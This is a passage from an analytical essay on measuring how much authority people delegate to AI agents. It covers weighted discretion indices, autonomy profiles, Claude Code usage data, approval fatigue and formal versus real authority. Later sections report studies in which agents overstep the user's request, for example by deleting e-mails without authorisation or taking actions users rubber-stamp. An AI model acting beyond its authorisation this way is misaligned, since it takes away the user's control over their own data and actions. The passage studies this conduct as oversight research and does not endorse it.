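The owner can also reduce the vagueness. Zhu and Cai want software to translate a request into explicit permissions, with named resources, spending limits and an expiry date. In a similar example from *Toward a Science of Intent*, an agent may rebook a trip by itself only if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. Once the limits are explicit, a coder can count them, though a cap of 200 and a cap of 20,000 would still count the same.

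### Weighted limits

The first repair gives stronger limits more weight. Each limit gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the agent's discretion it removes. The agent keeps (1 − *w*₁) × (1 − *w*₂) of its discretion over an action with two limits, all of it over an action without limits, and none over a forbidden action. The score is the average of these shares over all 20 types of action.

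Suppose an approval has a weight of 0.9, a log or report 0.1, and every other limit 0.5. The scores are then

A: 4 × 0.9 / 20 = 0.18

B: 13.75 / 20 = 0.69

C: 18 × 0.1 / 20 = 0.09.

In B, the ten actions without limits contribute 10 of the 13.75 points. Adding a log to every action in B would now lower its score only to 0.62. A score can't be negative, however many limits are added.

B ranks above A whatever the weights are, because its ten unlimited actions alone give it 0.5 and A can't score more than 0.2. The order of A and C depends on the weights. For example, if a log has a weight of 0.1, C ranks above A when an approval has a weight below 0.8.

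That weight is hard to justify precisely, and it may differ between B and C. B's user has to check only payments and refunds, while C's user has to check everything. Zhu and Cai warn that someone shown every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds, so each of the 18 approvals in C might remove less discretion than each of the two in B.

Political scientists have tried weighting too. Franchino and colleagues describe Gastinger and Dür's index of the European Commission's discretion in external relations, which weights five indicators by how often they appear. This avoids relying on the coder's judgement, but how often a limit appears doesn't show how strong it is. For example, logs are probably both the most common limit on office agents and one of the weakest.

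Weights can also represent stakes. If paying invoices, issuing refunds, signing contracts and changing access rights each count ten times as much as any other action, A and C tie at 3.6/56, or 0.064, while B scores 0.28. If they count more than ten times as much, C ranks above A. Whether A's or C's owner has handed over more authority therefore depends on whether paying an invoice is more than ten times as important as booking a meeting room, which the assessor has to judge.

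Weighting actions also removes the effect of splitting one action into several, if the parts share the original action's weight. Somebody has to enforce this, because a company that wants a low score could split its agent's forbidden actions into parts and give each part the full weight.

### A level for each action

The second repair assigns levels to actions rather than agents, which is closer to what Sheridan and Verplank intended. On the user-role scale, with 0 for a forbidden action, A has four actions at level 5 and 16 at 0. B has 16 at level 5, two at level 4 and two at 0. C has 18 at level 1 and two at 0.

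B's level is at least as high as A's and C's on every action, so B ranks first without any weights. A is higher than C on four actions and lower on 14, so A and C can't be ranked this way. Splitting an action can't change this result, because each part keeps the action's level.

This seems the best fix for someone who wants a ranking with few assumptions. It uses only the order of the levels, so it avoids the problem with averaging ordinal scores. It also leaves A and C unranked, which is correct given how much their order depends on the weights. It still doesn't account for stakes. It also leaves out B's spending caps, since an agent that books travel without asking is at level 5 with or without a cap.

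One type of action may also need more than one level. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector agent that sorts incoming documents and e-mails each one to the right department. The original design required an expert to approve every dispatch, but the team dropped this requirement from the deployed version as the classifier became more accurate. The agent now works at level 5 when the classifier's confidence is above a set threshold and at level 4, with expert review, when it is below. A complete description has to include this threshold because it determines how often the agent acts alone.

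Long lists are also hard to handle. Twenty levels for each set-up are manageable, but Hsu and colleagues report that Stripe's internal platform connects its agents to more than a thousand skills and tools. The tools available on such platforms can also change between sessions.

An owner can instead set rules for classes of action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes, R0 to R4, by how reversible they are. When software relies on a tool's own description, it puts read-only tools in R0 and tools that reach outside a closed system in R4. Within a closed system, it puts destructive tools in R3 and the rest in R1. Unknown tools also go in R4, so an agent doesn't gain freedom because someone forgot to describe a tool.

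By default, the software asks for approval of actions in classes R2 to R4. For R0 and R1, it leaves the existing permissions in force, so a low class doesn't guarantee that the agent may act alone. An owner can lower an action's class by saving the previous state first. In the office example, deleting old files would normally be R3 and need approval, but it could become R1 if the software confirms a backup before each deletion. If the backup fails, the deletion returns to R3.

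This makes the approval rules depend on stakes, at least roughly, but reversibility isn't all that matters. Correcting a customer's address and changing their credit limit might both be R1, and a company may want a human to approve only the credit limit change.

### A profile without a total

The third fix is to stop combining the parts. Safin and Balta's autonomy and agency levels already make a short profile. A has autonomy level 5, and its agency level is 4 because its agent's changes are easy to reverse. B has autonomy level 4 and agency level 5. C has autonomy level 1, but its agency level stays at 5 even though the user approves every payment, because approval doesn't make a payment easier to reverse.

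Hsu and colleagues propose a fuller profile, which they describe as "not a scalar score". It states how autonomous an agent is, the domain it works in, which classes of action it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. Their five autonomy tiers, T0 to T4, are adapted from the SAE levels and similar schemes, and their twelve classes of action run from reading data to creating other agents. Applied to the office agent, the main parts might look like this:

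| Part of the profile | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T4, no approval at the time | T3, asks in defined cases | T1, a person starts each action |
| Most consequential permitted class | Changing internal records | Moving money | Moving money |
| Main controls | Log | Caps, reports, consultation and approval of payments | Approval of every action |

T4 also requires software to block everything outside the agent's remit, so A qualifies only if its 16 forbidden actions are technically impossible. An instruction not to pay invoices wouldn't be enough.

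The profile shows that A is the most autonomous and that B and C have the more serious powers. An agent that fails a critical safety condition can't receive a profile, however well it does otherwise, whereas an average could let high scores offset the failure. Presgraves likewise considers the profile of separate ratings, rather than their averages, "the meaningful output".

Listing the parts separately can hide how they interact. Shajari notes that the largest order a trading agent may place can depend on the asset or on how autonomously the agent is acting. In set-up B, the spending caps apply to supplies and travel but not to refunds, and a table with one row for controls doesn't show this difference. Shajari's format also distinguishes prohibited actions from unspecified ones, and permits neither. This is useful because an owner who hasn't thought about an action hasn't necessarily delegated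 it.

Profiles are also hard to compare across organisations. Hsu and colleagues allow comparative grades only when an independent assessor has tested the agents in a shared environment. Otherwise, the results apply only to the institution's own environment. Their proposal is a working draft, and its standard vocabulary will help only if different institutions describe the same agent in the same terms.

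Zhu and Cai argue that research on delegation doesn't need a single autonomy score. They propose "justified delegation", which means giving a system more authority only when there is evidence that it is competent, stays within its permissions, reveals what it has changed and can return to a safe state if something goes wrong. A narrow agent may deserve wide use within its area if the evidence for it is strong, while a more capable agent may deserve less authority if its actions are hard to check.

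They argue that a single score hides the variables that matter most. One laboratory system might plan new experiments but need a person to move the samples. Another might run an instrument day and night but follow a fixed procedure, and a third might coordinate many devices but ask a scientist to approve every decision. Ranking these systems on one scale would require deciding how much planning is equivalent to a night of unsupervised work, and the answer would be of little use to anyone running a laboratory.

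This is convincing for someone who has to decide what one agent may do. The owner of the office agent can ask whether it is reliable enough to send refunds without approval, and an index of 0.514 doesn't help with that. But Zhu and Cai ask how much authority is justified, while an insurer comparing hundreds of clients also wants to know which of them have handed over more. Reading hundreds of profiles takes time, and the insurer will probably rank the clients informally, using unwritten weights.

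A regulator may not need a total. A rule covering any agent that can spend money without a human's approval would depend on only two parts of the profile. It would apply to B, whose agent orders supplies and books travel by itself, but not to A or C. The regulator would have to decide which powers matter, but it wouldn't have to set their relative weights, such as how much a meeting room counts compared with an invoice.

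## Authority granted on paper and authority exercised in use

Autonomy levels and discretion indices usually describe a design or a text. An assessor can take a driving feature's level from the manufacturer's intentions, or score a law from its summary, without observing how anyone uses the authority granted. The authority exercised can be greater or less than that. A user may approve whatever an agent proposes, or may keep stepping in even though the settings let the agent run alone.

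### Usage records from Claude Code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses records from two sources to measure how people supervise its agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, researchers could follow a session from start to finish. On the API, which customers use to connect Claude to their own software, they could see only single tool calls, such as one edit to a file, but from thousands of customers. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the records, so Claude made the classifications that depended on the records' content.

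When the data were collected, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval, which removes these requests, in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. This share is based on a setting, so it measures how much authority users have granted rather than how closely they watch the agent. Part of the rise may also occur because people who distrust the agent stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

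Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the published rates don't show that people interrupt most in the sessions they auto-approve, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Not every interruption is a correction. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

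Anthropic also measured how long turns lasted. The median stayed near 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell partway back after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly.

The length of a turn is a poor measure of authority because it depends partly on how fast the model generates output. Anthropic has a fast mode for one model that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. In that mode, a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes, even if the agent made the same decisions.

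On the API, 80 percent of tool calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval rule, and 73 percent seemed to have a human involved. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. However, customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 percent) than for the simplest ones (87 percent).

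Claude also scored tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. So people do run agents like the office agent in set-up A, which works alone on minor jobs.

All these figures come from customers of one company, Anthropic, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering. Programmers can test an agent's output before they release it, so people may supervise agents differently in law or medicine. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers feel comfortable giving its agents more freedom.

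### Who made the decisions

Approval settings and turn lengths don't measure who makes the choices during a session. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined this in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (such as what to do and what counts as done) and execution (such as which files to change), and credited each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

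Claude's share of the decisions is close to a delegation ratio calculated from behaviour. A single share combining planning and execution would depend, like the statutory ratio, on how finely the coder divided the work. Anthropic largely avoids this problem by reporting the two separately.

The researchers also counted how many actions Claude took after each prompt. It took about eight when the user made over 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions. But Claude also took more actions per prompt for users whom the classifier rated as experts in the task, about 12 compared with five for novices. A long unsupervised run can mean that the user has handed over the planning or has specified the job so well that Claude has little to ask about.

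The study leaves out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and probably includes much of the most autonomous work. The shares it reports also depend on how a model classified each transcript. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger model on the majority of sessions, but many sessions could still be misclassified.

### One product at several levels

These records make it hard to give Claude Code a single level. With manual approval, the user is roughly an approver in Feng and colleagues' scheme, and with full auto-approval, the user is more like an observer. But an observer can only switch the agent off, whereas a Claude Code user can interrupt with a correction and let it continue. If the user also makes most of the planning decisions, an assessor could justify a level as low as 1 or 2 for the same session.

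Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action instead of the user. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approval. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, so two companies could be using the same software at different levels of autonomy.

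On the Sheridan–Verplank scale, a routine action moves from level 5, where it needs the human's approval, to about level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the human. The level rises even if the classifier stops more harmful actions than the user did, because the scale measures only the human's part. A discretion index might not change at all, because approval by another body replaces approval by the principal, and each counts as one type of constraint.

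### Approval without attention

Anthropic's main safety argument for auto mode was that approving permission requests had become a habit. Users approved 97 percent of them, but that rate by itself is weak evidence of habit, since an attentive user should also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent are harmless.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while a classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

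The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also published the results in support of a product change. The decline during sessions is consistent with waning attention, but testers who approve everything quickly might also get through more requests and so make up more of the later data.

This is a problem for an index that gives every approval a fixed, high weight, even if real users are several times more careful. If approvals removed 13.6 percent of the office agent's discretion instead of 90 percent, set-up C would score 0.78 and overtake B, which scores 0.76, even though no setting had changed.

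Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a similar gap among people without a professional software background. The 113 participants each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The agent carried out 148 overreaching actions in this group, and participants had approved 133 of them.

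At four rules each, the group had 35 members. Together they faced 245 overreaching actions and blocked about 40 percent of them. Another group, which decided on each action separately, blocked about 60 percent. A coder who read the standing rules would find limits on most kinds of consequential action, but the participants mostly waived those limits when the agent asked. They still refused much more often than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because seven of the 18 actions each participant saw were out of bounds, whereas the testers faced one in a long session.

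According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence, request further checks and overrule the recommendation. Otherwise, approval may become a formality, and the person may take the blame for results they couldn't control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI also erodes the skills overseers need. If they are right, an approval rule can weaken over the years even if its wording stays the same.

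### Formal and real authority

Economists described this gap long before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. For example, top executives have formal authority over their divisions' projects but often rubber-stamp them.

In their model, a principal and a subordinate both investigate possible projects. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed one accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, because it is worth something to her on average and a blind choice could turn out much worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

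(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose the subordinate is informed 90 percent of the time and the principal 60 percent. The subordinate then has real authority in 36 percent of cases. If overwork leaves the principal informed only 10 percent of the time, the subordinate's real authority rises to 81 percent of cases, although the principal still has the right to make every decision.

How much this costs the principal depends on how well their interests match. If her own favourite is worth *B* to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth α*B* on average, she can expect

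*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

before the cost of her own effort. In the example, overwork reduces this from 0.92*B* to 0.83*B* when α is 0.9, but from 0.67*B* to 0.26*B* when α is 0.2. Rubber-stamping is a rational response to being uninformed in this model, and it does little harm if the subordinate wants nearly the same thing. Besides overload, Aghion and Tirole find that urgent decisions and having several superiors increase a subordinate's real authority.

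Claude Code's users seem to behave much as the model predicts. They usually know what they want built, and they rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval. Judging one command among hundreds takes technical knowledge and time, and they rejected only 3 percent of permission requests. Users therefore seem to keep real authority over the plan while losing much of it over individual actions, even when they have formal authority over both. Aghion and Tirole also expect subordinates to show more initiative when their superior interferes less, but this may not carry over to AI agents, which may have no equivalent incentive.

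*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that advise managers. A system that chooses which options to present and how to frame them can gain real authority even though managers still sign off on every decision. The submersible's operator was in a similar position, having seen only three of forty places for the hook.

Park also considers the company that supplies the model. It trains the model towards certain values, and its customers can change their prompts and procedures but can't undo that training. Park calls this "stacked delegation". He represents the supplier's constraint as a maximum distance κ between the system's usual recommendations and any others it can be brought to make. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. If the system normally recommends one of two options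 with probability *p*, getting it to favour the other requires at least

κ = ½ ln(1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))).

This value is 0.51 when *p* is 0.90 and 1.61 when *p* is 0.99, so a strong default is much harder to reverse. In experiments with 20 two-option scenarios, an open model became substantially less able to change its recommendation after alignment training, which adjusts a model towards its developer's values. Commercial models were at least as rigid, though Park could only infer the cause, because their developers keep the training secret. A manager can still overrule the advice, but an assessor who reads only the organisation's own instructions will miss the supplier's influence on that advice.

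### Actual discretion in the European Union

Scholars of the European Union have tried to measure discretion in practice as well as in law. In *Measuring actual discretion of the European Commission*, Gastinger and Heldt (2022) distinguish the discretion that legislators design into a law from the discretion the Commission actually has. They use the discretion index to guide their investigation of practice, and illustrate this with the Development Cooperation Instrument, an EU law on development aid.

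A discretion index is useful for studying authority in use because it already lists the powers and limits to investigate. If a law requires the Commission to consult national governments, for example, a researcher can find out whether it did so and whether their objections changed anything. The researcher can then score the answers on the same index to compare the law's design with practice.

Gastinger and Heldt conclude that researchers should now prioritize actual discretion, because software can calculate designed discretion accurately enough for all EU secondary legislation. This seems optimistic, since Franchino and colleagues' program, published a year later, still agreed only moderately with hand coding. A single law also can't show how far practice usually departs from design.

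In *Of Principal(s') Interest?*, Gastinger and Adriaensen (2019) studied how much discretion the Commission had in practice when negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a proposed trade agreement with the United States. They used the interest of the Commission's principals in each of 27 chapters as a proxy for discretion, assuming that negotiators have more freedom where nobody is paying attention. From surveys and interviews with the negotiators, checked against public sources, they concluded that the principals constrained the Commission rather tightly. The Council followed every chapter, while citizens and the European Parliament concentrated on selected chapters, often the same ones.

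A negotiator who expects the Council to object may drop a proposal before anyone has to intervene, so a lack of interventions doesn't prove a lack of control. Counts of interruptions have the same problem, since Claude Code's users may have less to interrupt because the agent asks first. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Measuring a principal's interest helps with this problem, but interest is only a proxy, because a principal can follow a negotiation closely and still fail to change the result.

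### Why a measure of the grant is still useful

The grant is the part of an agent's authority that the principal can set directly. The owner of an office agent can forbid refunds immediately, but can't guarantee that a person reviewing the agent's requests will still be paying attention after two hundred of them. A legislature can likewise require a spending cap or a stop button before anyone uses an agent. Usage records exist only afterwards, and often only the supplier has them.

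The authority granted to an agent is also the standard for judging how the agent uses it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which e-mails could be archived or deleted. The agent archives and deletes several on its own. No important message is lost, so the agent would pass a test that checks only for harm, but it has done more than the user authorised.

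To detect such cases, they specified for each of 286 tasks what the user wanted and which actions would exceed the request. They ran every task with 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and agent software. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0 percent when the agent consulted the user before completing the task and 21.6 percent when it didn't, though consulting may not have caused the difference. The tasks recreated pressures from real incidents and left the forbidden actions technically possible, so agents may overstep less often in everyday work. Still, a score calculated from the user's instructions would underestimate the authority these agents exercised.

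Within a grant of authority, a "never" rule that software enforces is more reliable than an "ask" rule, which works only if the user considers each request. A coder could record software-enforced limits separately from those that depend on a human. An organisation could check its approval rules by occasionally inserting a test request that its staff ought to refuse.

Anthropic argues that laws should focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters, rather than require them to approve every action. The results from its testers support this, but in Yan's experiment, approving each action separately blocked more overreach than standing rules did and at least as much as automated review. The best arrangement may therefore depend on how many requests a person has to judge. A legislature that followed Anthropic's advice would still have to regulate the authority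 granted on paper, for example by requiring a readable record of the agent's actions and a stop button that works.
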